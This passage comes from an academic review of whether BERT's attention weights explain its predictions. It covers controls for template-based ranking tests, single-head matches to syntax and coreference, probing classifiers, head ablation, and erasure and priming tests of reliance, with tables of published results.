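Nam and colleagues had a good reason to use template sentences. Ordinary sentences can contain any number of clues to a word's meaning, including causes, contrasts and words that often occur together, which is why the people who rated informativeness for the two training sets got no list of clue types. If one word in a natural sentence ranks high and another ranks low, it may only be because the experimenter overlooked a clue. A template avoids this problem, and its other words stay the same from sentence to sentence.

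This control would allow a clean comparison within a relation, such as between IsA pairs that are closely associated and IsA pairs that are not. But Nam and colleagues wanted to learn which types of relation the model identifies, which requires comparing one relation with another. In that comparison, the template changes along with the relation, so the design can't separate their effects.

One remedy is to put unrelated pair words, like those in BLESS, into the same templates. For each relation, the quantity of interest would then be the difference between two average normalised ranks:

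$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{related}} - \bar{r}_{\text{unrelated}}$$

A $D$ close to 0 would suggest that position or template wording explains the ranks, even if both averages were high. With 1,880 IsA sentences and as many controls, the test could detect a difference of just over 0.02, even if ranks varied as much as in a random order.

The choice of unrelated words matters, because some words may attract attention in any sentence. "Animal" could rank high in every IsA sentence because it is a typical category name. Research on older methods ran into a similar problem. In *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations*, Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to recognise hypernyms, which are more general terms such as "animal" for "dog". It scored 91.8% at telling hypernyms from random words, against 64.1% for a baseline. But when they checked what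 it had learned, it seemed more likely to have learned which words are typical hypernyms than the relation itself.

They found this by switching words between true pairs, producing pairs such as "banana" with "animal" and "elephant" with "fruit". Chersoni, Rambelli and Santus (2016) report in *CogALex-V Shared Task* that up to 100% of the switched pairs were classified as hypernyms when the training data contained no such pairs. Adding some to the training data greatly reduced the error. Switched pairs would also suit the ranking test, because the same words would appear in the same positions equally often in both sets of sentences. A difference in rank could then come only from how the words were paired.

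Much of the material for this control already exists. Santus, Gladkova and colleagues (2016) switched words in a subset of EVALution to make 5,287 unrelated pairs, such as "accident" with "fish", as described in *The CogALex-V Shared Task on the Corpus-Based Identification of Semantic Relations*. Two people removed pairs that held one of the task's four relations, but left in some that are only associated, such as "coffee" and "cup". These associated pairs would help to separate association from the labelled relations.

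The same competition suggests that unrelated words are not a sufficient control. Seven systems classified pairs of words as related or unrelated, and six of them also classified the type of relation. The best F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.790 for the first task and only 0.445 for the second. Attention weights could likewise distinguish "record" from an unrelated noun without reflecting that an account is a kind of record. Putting antonyms into the Synonym template would test this. If "cold" ranks as high as "warm" when each completes "hot can be used with the same meaning of", the ranking reflects association at most.

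The other remedy is to move the pair word. This is easy for synonyms and antonyms, because both relations hold in either direction. The competition's versions of these two templates put the second word of the pair first, as in "sweet can be used with the same meaning as candy". For IsA, "One kind of record is an account" puts the pair word before the target. If a pair word stays near the top in both orders, its rank can't be due to its coming last. Testing several wordings for each relation would also show how much of a score comes from the phrase "can be used with" and how much from synonymy.

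New sentences would also have to fix a defect in the word list. EVALution stores words as stems, so "building" appears as "build", and one of its IsA pairs links "stable" to "build". The template turns this pair into "stable is a kind of build", which hardly expresses the relation the raters had in mind. Other pairs hold for only one sense of a word. For example, "fire" and "shoot" are synonyms only as verbs. Even a model that ranked words by meaning could go wrong on such sentences, so some low scores may be due to the data.

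### From a high rank to reliance

If the controls came out well and related words ranked above unrelated ones in every position, attention would agree with the labels for a reason connected to meaning. This still wouldn't show whether BERT relies on those words. One reason is that the labels contain no information about BERT, since EVALution's raters judged only whether the sentences were true.

Reliance also means that some output depends on a word. For the off-the-shelf layers, Nam and colleagues read the weights but never recorded which word BERT would predict for the target, so the ranking test has no output whose dependence on "record" the weights could show.

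The added layer outputs only a single number, which predicts how informative the text is. Replacing "record" with "container" in "An account is a type of record" gives a reader a very different idea of what an account is. But the sentence is about as informative as before, so the predicted number might hardly change. Even weights that perfectly reflected what this number depends on could therefore fail to identify the word that determines the target's meaning. Nam and colleagues did show that the number is useful: when they trained other models to represent words as vectors, the sentences predicted to be least informative generally gave worse results. This supports the prediction but doesn't test the individual weights.

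A low rank is also weak evidence that a word goes unused. Ranks don't show how much the weights differ, so the lowest-ranked word may contribute almost as much as the highest-ranked one. BERT has also mixed the words' vectors before the added layer uses them, so the pair word could affect the output through its neighbours even when its own position has the smallest weight.

Nam and colleagues conclude that learned attention can give explanations that "match human intuition" about which words help a reader, which is a claim about plausibility. The scores for the four relations where both words beat chance are compatible with this claim, subject to the doubts about templates. As one of several next steps, they suggest changing individual words to find out which ones most affect the predictions, which could measure reliance directly.

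## Matching single attention heads to labelled syntax and meaning

Averaging the heads of a layer, as Nam and colleagues did, can hide a head that picks out the right word in every sentence. In 2019, several groups had already examined BERT's heads one by one and found some whose weights closely follow particular grammatical relations, but only weak signs of heads that follow relations of meaning. Experiments that remove heads have given mixed results on whether BERT's output depends on the heads that match these relations.

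### Scoring a head on grammar

Clark and colleagues ran off-the-shelf BERT on Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with labelled grammar. In this kind of labelling, every word in a sentence but one depends on another word, its governor (also called its "head", a term kept here for attention heads). In "the dog chased a cat", "cat" is the direct object of "chased", so "chased" is its governor.

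The test uses each attention head as a classifier that needs no training. For every word, the head's prediction is the other word that gets the most weight, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. If "cat" is the direct object of "chased", the prediction is correct when "cat" gives more weight to "chased" than to any other word. Clark and colleagues also scored the opposite direction, from governor to dependent. For words that BERT had split, they used the combined weights of the pieces. As in the ranking test, only the order of the weights matters. A head that puts 0.95 on [SEP] and 0.02 on "chased" still counts as correct, provided no other word gets more than 0.02.

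Word order alone is enough to guess many of these relations, since a word like "the" often comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word a set number of places away. For direct objects, the best rule picks the word two places to the left of the object, which finds the verb in "chased a cat" but not in "chased a black cat". The table shows nine of the relations. The first number in each head's name is its layer.

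| Relation | Example (dependent → governor) | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | cat → chased | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| Determiner | the → dog | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 42.6 |
| Passive auxiliary | was → eaten | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Object of a preposition | house → in | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| Possessive | her → book | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 | 32.8 |
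| Subject | dog → chased | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 13.0 |
| Verb particle | up → gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 7.7 |
| Adjective | black → cat | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 7.3 |
| Noun modifier | oil → price | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 0.2 |

A head's accuracy means little unless it is compared with a baseline. Head 4-10 finds the governor of 70.4% of noun modifiers, but so does a rule that always picks the next word. The large gains over the baseline for direct objects and determiners are more impressive, because a head can only achieve them by adjusting to the sentence. They still don't show that the head follows a linguist's description of grammar. Picking the nearest noun to the right would find the governor of most determiners, and Clark and colleagues didn't test rules that combine word order with parts of speech.

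The best single head finds the right governor for 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. Clark and colleagues conclude that individual heads specialise in particular relations and that none captures the structure of a whole sentence.

These results also affect how to interpret the ranking test. In "An account is a kind of record", the standard analysis makes "kind" the governor of "account" and "of" the governor of "record". No grammatical relation directly connects the target word, "account", with the pair word, "record". A head that followed grammar perfectly would therefore rank the cue word, "kind", first for "account" and need not rank "record" highly. A low rank for the pair word could mean that a head accurately tracks something other than meaning.

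### Picking the best of 144 heads

Each score in the table is the highest of 288, because 144 heads were each tested in two directions. Even if all 288 candidates were equally good, chance would make some score higher than others, so the highest score would probably be partly due to luck. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 40% and a relation has 100 labelled examples. The standard error is then about 5 percentage points, and the best of 288 independent candidates would typically score about 54%, almost three standard errors too high. With 10,000 examples, the best would typically score just over 41%.

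The usual remedy is to choose the head on one set of sentences and report its accuracy on another. Clark and colleagues don't mention doing this for single heads. The treebank has about a million words, so a 40-point gain on a common relation can't be luck, but the 0.2-point gain for noun modifiers easily could be. Their table shows only the most common relations and five others on which heads do well, so it doesn't represent how well heads match grammar in general.

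Testing on held-out sentences doesn't rule out a different kind of coincidence, where a head matches a relation only because of word position. Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half their weight on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one. Such a head will match any relation that usually holds between neighbours, even in new sentences. A baseline like the fixed offset can reveal this. Another useful baseline would be the best of 144 heads in a BERT with random parameters, which would show how well a head can match a relation without any training.

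The selection problem is more serious in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which looks for heads that track meaning. The labels come from FrameNet, a database that describes typical situations and the roles in them. For example, a commercial transaction has a buyer, a seller and goods, and verbs such as "sell" evoke it. Kovaleva and colleagues studied the links between the word that evokes a situation and the words that fill its roles. They kept only sentences of at most 12 tokens, to reduce the chance that a sentence evoked several situations. They also dropped any in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart, which left 473 sentences.

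Each head's score is its largest attention weight between the linked tokens in each sentence, averaged over all sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with scores of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads give a high weight from "agitated" to "he".

Kovaleva and colleagues note that both averages lie above the 99th percentile of the values for all heads. If that means the 144 averages, the usual way of calculating a percentile always puts exactly two heads above the 99th, barring ties, so the criterion would have produced two "semantic" heads even from random weights. The averages aren't very high either. Spreading attention evenly over 12 tokens would give each one 0.08, or 0.17 over the example's four words plus [CLS] and [SEP]. Taking the largest of several weights raises the figure further. A comparison with unlinked words at the same distances would have been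 more informative. Kovaleva and colleagues call the result limited evidence and suggest testing more relations.

Heads that match links between verbs and subjects, or between nouns and pronouns, were harder to identify. The candidate heads attend to the previous or next token, and English puts the linked words so close together that it is unclear whether these heads track the relation or only the position.

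### Heads that link mentions of the same thing

Coreference lies between grammar and meaning. Two mentions corefer if they stand for the same thing, as "the lawyer" and "her" might. For each mention that corefers with an earlier one, Clark and colleagues checked whether its main word, in a given attention head, gave the most weight to the main word of such an earlier mention. Head 5-4 did so 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention scored 27%, and picking the nearest mention with the same main word scored 52%. A system of hand-written rules, which also compares number, gender and person, scored 69%.

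The result is most interesting for mentions built around ordinary nouns, where head 5-4 scores 58%, well above the 40% from matching identical words and close to the 60% from the rules. Clark and colleagues suggest, with an example, that the head can match synonyms loosely. This is the closest their study comes to the relations in EVALution, but two nouns can refer to the same person in a story without having related dictionary meanings.

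Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, found a much weaker preference for the right word. They built sentences in which a second noun competes with the correct one, such as "the cat near the dog does sleep", and compared the weights linking the verb to each noun. Their confusion score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct noun's share, so an even split between two nouns gives 1 and putting all the weight on the correct noun gives 0. The average for these sentences was 0.97, or a share of about 51% for "cat". When the competing noun was inside a relative clause and differed in number, as in "the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep", the score fell to 0.81, or a share of about 57%. Reflexives such as "himself" gave similar results. These differences are statistically reliable and mostly in the direction expected from grammar, but small. But Lin and colleagues averaged all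 the heads in a layer, so their scores can't rule out a single head that almost always gives the right noun more weight.

### What a classifier can extract from many heads

If different heads specialise in different relations, no single head will show everything the weights contain. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, known as a probe, to combine all 144 while leaving BERT unchanged. The probability that word $i$ is the governor of word $j$ is

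$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^{(k)}_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^{(k)}_{ji}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are numbers learned from labelled sentences. The probe learns only 288 of these numbers, one for each direction of each head. A second version also receives GloVe vectors, which represent each word without its context, so it can rely on head 8-11 for "the" and on other heads for other words.

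| Information given to the classifier | Governors found (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always picks the next word) | 26 |
| GloVe vectors and attention from a mostly random BERT | 30 |
| GloVe vectors and the distance between the words | 58 |
| BERT's attention only | 61 |
| BERT's attention and GloVe vectors | 77 |

The second row is a control, because a probe learns from labels and could learn grammar by itself, succeeding whatever attention weights it received. When the attention comes from a BERT with trained word and position vectors but random parameters elsewhere, the probe finds only 30% of governors. Most of the 77% must therefore come from what BERT learned in training.

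Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Understands Semantic Relations*, applied the same idea to facts. They used 95 relations from WikiData, a public database of facts, that an earlier project had automatically aligned with Wikipedia sentences. In "Moscow is the capital of Russia", "capital" expresses the relation between "Russia" and "Moscow". These three words have six attention weights between them in each head, so 144 heads give 864 numbers. Using only these numbers, a simple classifier identified which of the 95 relations a sentence expressed, with an F1 score of 0.863. The score was 0.018 when the numbers came from a randomly initialised BERT.

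Chizhikova and colleagues say attention expresses this information in much the same way as the outputs of BERT's layers, but classifiers given those outputs scored above 0.99. The gap probably doesn't come entirely from information about relations. The output vector at "capital" also contains plenty of information about the word itself, which is nearly enough to identify the relation. Attention weights contain much less information about word identity, so their score of 0.863 is more impressive than the comparison suggests.

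The three words correspond to a target, a pair word and a cue word. Weights between the pair word and the cue word were more useful than those between the target and the pair word. This makes sense, because two people's names don't show whether one is the other's mother or spouse. The ranking test uses only attention from the target, so it leaves out these more useful weights.

Chizhikova and colleagues found no heads specific to one relation. The information was spread over many heads, and similar relations had similar patterns, so the classifier tended to confuse writers with composers and screenwriters. The method also performs much worse on raw text, where it first has to find the three words. In their comparison with another extraction system, its F1 score was 0.312 on text from the collection it was trained on and 0.208 on a second data set.

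A successful classifier shows that the weights contain information, but not that BERT uses it. The probe's 288 numbers are not part of BERT, and BERT need not combine the heads in the same way. A single head can also match the labels without affecting the output. Its contribution is its weights multiplied by its value vectors, so if those vectors were all zero, it would contribute nothing, however well its weights matched the labels. Clark and colleagues accept this, but they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, and they consider a head that tracks grammar an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it for a task.

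Newer work on BERT shows how far the two can come apart. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, compared ways of judging whether sentences are acceptable English, using the CoLA collection of linguists' examples. One method reduces each head to four statistics:

- how evenly it spreads its weight
- how much weight positions give to themselves
- the average size of the largest weight
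- how much the weights differ between the two directions

A simple classifier on these 576 numbers reached a Matthews correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing) of 0.639 on sentences from the same sources as the training data. The fine-tuned BERT that supplied the weights reached 0.599. On sentences from other sources, BERT scored higher, at 0.545 to the classifier's 0.508. The uncertainty intervals overlap in both cases. AlMarri could recalculate BERT's scores from saved predictions but had only the recorded totals for the classifier, so the classifier's scores deserve a little more caution.

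None of the four statistics identifies which context word received the weight. The classifier does about as well as BERT without that information, so its success can't show which words BERT relied on. AlMarri makes the same distinction between predicting well from attention and explaining the model faithfully.

*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) compares four sentence patterns, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top", in 800 sentences from fiction. For each head, Liu and Wu added up the attention that a word received from all the others and measured how well this total separated the patterns. The total for the object separated them best, followed by the total for the verb, while the subject contributed little. Yet from the second layer on, classifiers could identify the pattern with over 90% accuracy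 from the vector of the subject, the verb or the object. The attention a word receives is therefore a poor guide to how much information its vector holds. Liu and Wu infer that BERT distinguishes the patterns by focusing on the verb and object, but they didn't remove any heads to test this. One pattern also always has "way" as its object, which may explain some of the separation.

### Training a combination of heads to agree with people

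A probe can also learn to highlight the words that people consider important. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, built a probe called ExpNet for BERT models fine-tuned to classify text. These models classify from the final vector at [CLS], so ExpNet uses the attention weights from [CLS] to each token and from each token to [CLS]. The last layer's 12 heads give 24 weights per token, which a small network turns into a probability that the token is important.

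Mihaila used three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the acceptability of sentences (CoLA) and whether posts are hateful or offensive (HateXplain). Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and scored it on the third by how well the words it highlighted matched that task's labels.

| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training labels | Claude and people | Claude and people | Claude only |
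| ExpNet (F1) | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads (F1) | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random highlighting (F1) | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet beats plain attention on all three tasks, so averaging over heads evidently discards information about which words people find important. But people supplied training labels only for HateXplain. For the other two tasks, Mihaila used small sets of human examples to refine instructions for the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then labelled the training sentences. The version of ExpNet tested on HateXplain had therefore learned entirely from Claude's labels.

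It is less clear how the test labels were made. Mihaila's main text describes two people labelling the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences independently, while the appendix describes them checking some of the labels the language model had produced. People who check existing highlights may accept ones they wouldn't have chosen. On CoLA, random highlighting also beats every method except ExpNet, and the lower end of ExpNet's 95% interval is 0.389, nearly equal to the random score.

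Mihaila trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels applies here, because an explanation also has to work for the model's mistakes. Mihaila defends measuring agreement with people by arguing that deleting words produces unnatural text and that a model can compensate for the missing words. These are real problems for tests of reliance, but agreement with people still isn't evidence that BERT relied on the highlighted words. Because ExpNet is trained to agree with people, it could highlight the words a person would choose even where BERT used others.

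### Removing heads

Researchers test whether a head matters by disabling it and measuring the change in the model's performance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found that they could remove a large proportion of heads from trained models without a significant loss in performance, and could even reduce some layers to a single head. Clark and colleagues note that many heads may therefore have no function worth explaining.

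The best evidence that matching heads matter comes from a translation model. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head a gate that could switch it off and trained the model with a penalty on the number of open gates. In translation from English to Russian, switching off 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by only 0.15. Heads with specialised roles, many of them linguistically interpretable, were the last to be switched off. If BERT behaves the same way, its grammatical heads may be among its more important ones, but translation may require grammar in ways that BERT's tasks do not.

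Kovaleva and colleagues tested BERT itself after fine-tuning it on seven language tasks. They disabled a head by making it give every token the same weight, which removes the learned pattern but still lets information flow. Disabling either of the two heads that had stood out on FrameNet did not lower accuracy on any task. They conclude that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on the information in these heads' learned patterns.

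That conclusion is narrower than it seems. They had found the two heads in off-the-shelf BERT but disabled them in fine-tuned copies, and tasks such as spotting paraphrases may not require working out who did what. The heads also matched the FrameNet relations only weakly, so disabling them is not a good test of whether tracking meaning matters.

Disabling some heads improved performance by up to 1.2 percentage points. Disabling the whole first layer improved it by 3.2 points on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. These are the largest gains among many heads and layers, so the selection problem applies again and luck may explain part of them. RTE's validation set has 277 examples, so 3.2 points is nine more correct answers. Luck is a less likely explanation for the same paper's finding that disabling a randomly chosen head helped on average on two of the tasks.

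In one case, disabling heads and inspecting their weights led to the same conclusion. Kovaleva and colleagues first found that the models for RTE and for rating sentence similarity depended on the same two heads, 4-1 and 2-12. They then looked at the heads' weights and found high values on words that occurred in both sentences of a pair. Comparing the two sentences word by word is a sensible strategy for both tasks.

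How a head is removed can affect the result. Kadem and Zheng describe setting a head's output to zero, or replacing it with its average over many texts, as alternatives to even weights. Later layers may never receive a zero output in normal use, so a drop in performance could reflect the strange input as much as the loss of the head. Using the average reduces this risk.

Removing heads one at a time also underestimates the importance of heads that duplicate each other, just as deleting one of two repeated clues can make both look unimportant. BERT's heads plausibly do duplicate each other, since Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar weights. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes the effect in a small theoretical model, where the number of heads that can be removed without much loss is roughly the number of heads minus the number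 of features to detect. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), later experiments also found that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads.

One could test head 8-10 directly by masking the verb in sentences such as "the dog [MASK] a cat", disabling the head in off-the-shelf BERT and measuring how far the probability of "chased" falls. Disabling other heads in layer 8 would give a baseline, and disabling 8-10 together with any head that has similar weights would check whether they do the same job. If the probability fell much further without 8-10 than without the other heads in its layer, the head's match with grammar would also be evidence of what BERT's prediction depends on.

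## Changing the context words and measuring BERT's predictions

An experimenter can measure how much BERT relies on each context word by removing that word and recording how far the probability of the hidden target word falls. The experimenter can then rank the words by reliance and compare this ranking with the ranking by attention weight. These tests show that related words do affect BERT's predictions, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. Their main weakness is that removing words often leaves text unlike anything in BERT's training data.

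### Removing one word at a time

The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one context word at a time and puts it back before removing the next. For a target word $t$ in a sentence $C$, the effect of the context word at position $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \log_2 P(t \mid C) - \log_2 P(t \mid C_{-j})$$

where $C_{-j}$ is the sentence without that word. With logarithms to base 2, a value of 1 means that removing the word halves the target's probability. A fall from 0.40 to 0.20 counts the same as a fall from 0.04 to 0.02, which makes it easier to compare sentences with easy and hard gaps.

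Suppose BERT gives "dog" a probability of 0.080 in "A [MASK] is a kind of animal", and the experimenter replaces each context word in turn with a second [MASK]. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Context word | Probability of "dog" after removal | Fall in log-probability | Rank by fall | Attention weight from the target | Rank by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.070 | 0.19 | 5 | 0.14 | 2 |
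| is | 0.050 | 0.68 | 3 | 0.22 | 1 |
| a | 0.084 | −0.07 | 6 | 0.03 | 6 |
| kind | 0.040 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.08 | 4 |
| of | 0.060 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| animal | 0.005 | 4.00 | 1 | 0.12 | 3 |

Removing "animal" cuts the probability to a sixteenth, so the prediction relies on it far more than on any other word, yet it ranks only third by attention. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, summarises how well the two rankings agree. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. Six words make 15 pairs, and the rankings agree on 10 and disagree on 5:

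$$\tau = \frac{10 - 5}{15} \approx 0.33$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A random order of six words would score 0.33 or higher about 23% of the time, so a single sentence like this is no evidence of agreement.

The correlation also counts every pair of words equally. An attention ranking that put "animal" first and "kind" second but reversed the other four words would score only 0.20, despite identifying the two words that matter most. A study should therefore also report how often the word with the largest attention weight is the one with the largest fall.

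In the table, removing "a" slightly raises the probability of "dog". Attention weights can't be negative, so a large weight doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) say in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that most studies of word importance don't make this distinction.

Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention with leave-one-out in an older type of network and found little correlation between them. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, object that a low correlation counts against attention only if leave-one-out is itself faithful. Repeated clues are one reason leave-one-out may not be faithful.

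### Adding a related or an unrelated word

People respond faster to "pilot" after seeing "airplane" than after seeing "table", which psychologists call semantic priming. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, looked for a similar effect in off-the-shelf BERT. They put a word related or unrelated to the missing word, called a prime, before a sentence with a gap, as in "airplane. I wanted to become a [MASK]." and "table. I wanted to become a [MASK]." Both versions have an extra word in the same position, a control that the ranking test on EVALution lacked.

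They call the effect of the related prime $R$ compared with the unrelated prime $U$ facilitation:

$$F = \log_2 P(t \mid R, C) - \log_2 P(t \mid U, C)$$

A positive value means that the target is more probable after the related word.

The primes and targets came from the Semantic Priming Project, which had measured the reaction times of 768 people. Misra and colleagues took the sentences from collections of simple stories and sorted them by how strongly they constrain the missing word. For example, "She opened the door using a ___" leaves fewer possibilities than "He lost the ___ yesterday". They scored constraint as the highest probability BERT gives to any word in the gap when there is no prime, averaged over BERT-base and the larger BERT-large. They kept 2,112 sets of a target and two primes, and gave each target one sentence from each of ten levels of constraint. They also used a neutral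 sentence, "the last word of this sentence is [MASK]", which gives no clue to the target's meaning.

In both sizes of BERT, related primes had the largest effect in the neutral sentence, and the effect shrank gradually as the constraint increased. An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Lexical Relations in BERT using Semantic Priming*, had reported priming only under minimal constraint. Misra and colleagues conclude that BERT relies less on single related words when the sentence already provides enough information.

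They then examined the ten most common relations separately.

| Relation of prime to target | Sets | Example (prime → target) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 418 | fury → anger |
| First word of a common phrase | 263 | stomach → ache |
| Member of the same category | 164 | sofa → bed |
| Antonym | 153 | shallow → deep |
| Second word of a common phrase | 151 | effect → cause |
| More general term | 131 | pasta → spaghetti |
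| Part of the same situation | 124 | court → judge |
| Perceptual property | 90 | tree → leaf |
| Functional property | 73 | ring → bell |
| Instrument | 35 | arrow → bow |

Facilitation declined as constraint increased for all ten relations. In the neutral sentence, it was considerably larger for synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category than for the other seven relations, which included more general terms, the counterpart of EVALution's IsA pairs. Misra and colleagues suggest that words in the top three relations may have occurred together more often in BERT's training text. Each relation was tested with different words, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the relation from how strongly the words are associated.

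$F$ could also be positive because the unrelated word lowers the target's probability, even if the related word doesn't raise it. Misra and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, which also requires the related prime to make the target more probable than it is with no prime. For BERT-base with single-word primes, at most 49% of cases passed this test at the eighth level of constraint and above. In these sentences, a related word is at least as likely to lower the target's probability as to raise it.

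For the sentence "she cooked up some eggs, [MASK], and toast", BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated prime "meteorite". After the related prime "pork", "bacon" was not among the five most probable words, so its probability was at most 0.03. In another example, the prime "drawing" reduced the probability of "painting" from 0.79 to 0.10, because BERT put "drawing" itself in the gap. Both predictions depend strongly on the related word, which makes the target less likely. If attention ranked "pork" first, it would correctly identify a word with a large effect, but a reader would probably assume that "pork" made "bacon" more likely.

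Misra and colleagues didn't record attention weights, so their experiment can't show whether attention follows these changes. An extension could correlate the attention weight from [MASK] to the prime with the absolute size of the prime's effect across inputs. BERT may also treat the prime differently from the pair word in "An account is a kind of record", because a full stop separates the prime from the sentence, while the pair word is part of the statement about the target.

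### Hiding words with an attention mask

Another way to remove a word's influence is to leave it in the text but block attention to it. An attention mask does this by setting the weights on a chosen token to zero in every head and layer, so no other position can take information from it. *How Relevant Are Selectional Preferences for Transformer-based Language Models?* (Metheniti, Van de Cruys and Hathout, 2020) used this method to study selectional preference, the tendency of a word to go with some words rather than others. For example, the verb "run" goes with "athlete" as its subject and "marathon" as its object, but not with "bassoon" and "banana".

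Metheniti and colleagues took their word pairs from SP-10K, a data set of about 10,000 pairs in five grammatical relations, with scores from 0 to 10 for how plausible people found each pair. They found 145,163 short web sentences containing 4,846 of these pairs. In each sentence, they replaced one word of the pair with [MASK] and recorded the probability BERT gave it. The other word is the governing word, which is the noun in noun-adjective pairs and the verb in all others. They used Kendall's τ to compare BERT's probabilities with the human scores under four conditions.

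| Relation | All words visible | Governing word hidden | Only governing word visible | All words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and subject | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Verb and direct object | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Noun and adjective | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Verb and adjective describing its subject | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Verb and adjective describing its object | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

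These figures weight every word pair equally. None reaches 0.4, the threshold Metheniti and colleagues set for a strong correlation. Weighting every sentence equally instead, so that common pairs dominate, gives mostly lower values, with a maximum of 0.29.

The differences between conditions are more informative than the overall level of correlation. Hiding the governing word lowers the correlation in all five relations, whichever way the results are averaged, which suggests that BERT's probabilities depend on that word. The correlation is usually highest when the governing word is the only one visible. This makes sense because the human raters also saw the pair without a sentence, and other visible words affect the probability in ways that a score for the pair alone doesn't reflect.

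Some governing words reached correlations above 0.4, but others fell below −0.4. Among verbs paired with subjects, "kill" and "strike" had strong positive correlations, while "shoot" and "confront" had strong negative ones. Metheniti and colleagues found no shared type of meaning within either group. They included any governing word with at least two pairs, and a word with only two pairs allows just one comparison of plausibility, however many sentences contain those pairs. Among so many words, some strong correlations in both directions are likely by chance.

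The experiment measures agreement with people as well as reliance, and BERT can rely on a word without its predictions matching people's judgements. BERT often gave common adjectives such as "new" and "small" a high probability regardless of how plausible people found the pair. Hiding a verb could therefore greatly change the probability of a word without changing the correlation. A more direct measure of reliance would be the fall in each word's log-probability when its governing word is hidden.

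### Removing the words that an explanation ranks highest

Leave-one-out tests every word separately, whereas the erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe remove an explanation's highest-ranked words together. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures of this kind for models that choose between labels. If $m(x)$ is the probability of the label the model chose for a text $x$, and $r$ is the set of highest-ranked words, then

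$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words, and $m(r)$ is the probability when only those words remain. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive. If removing the top words lowers this to 60%, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If the top words alone give 90%, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

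They compared four rankings on five tasks with a BERT-based model. The attention weights came from a layer added on top of BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order, so the results don't describe BERT's own 144 heads. The gradient ranking measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word's vector. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, records the model's predictions and fits a simple model to them. Each table cell gives comprehensiveness first, then sufficiency.

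| Task | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
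| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

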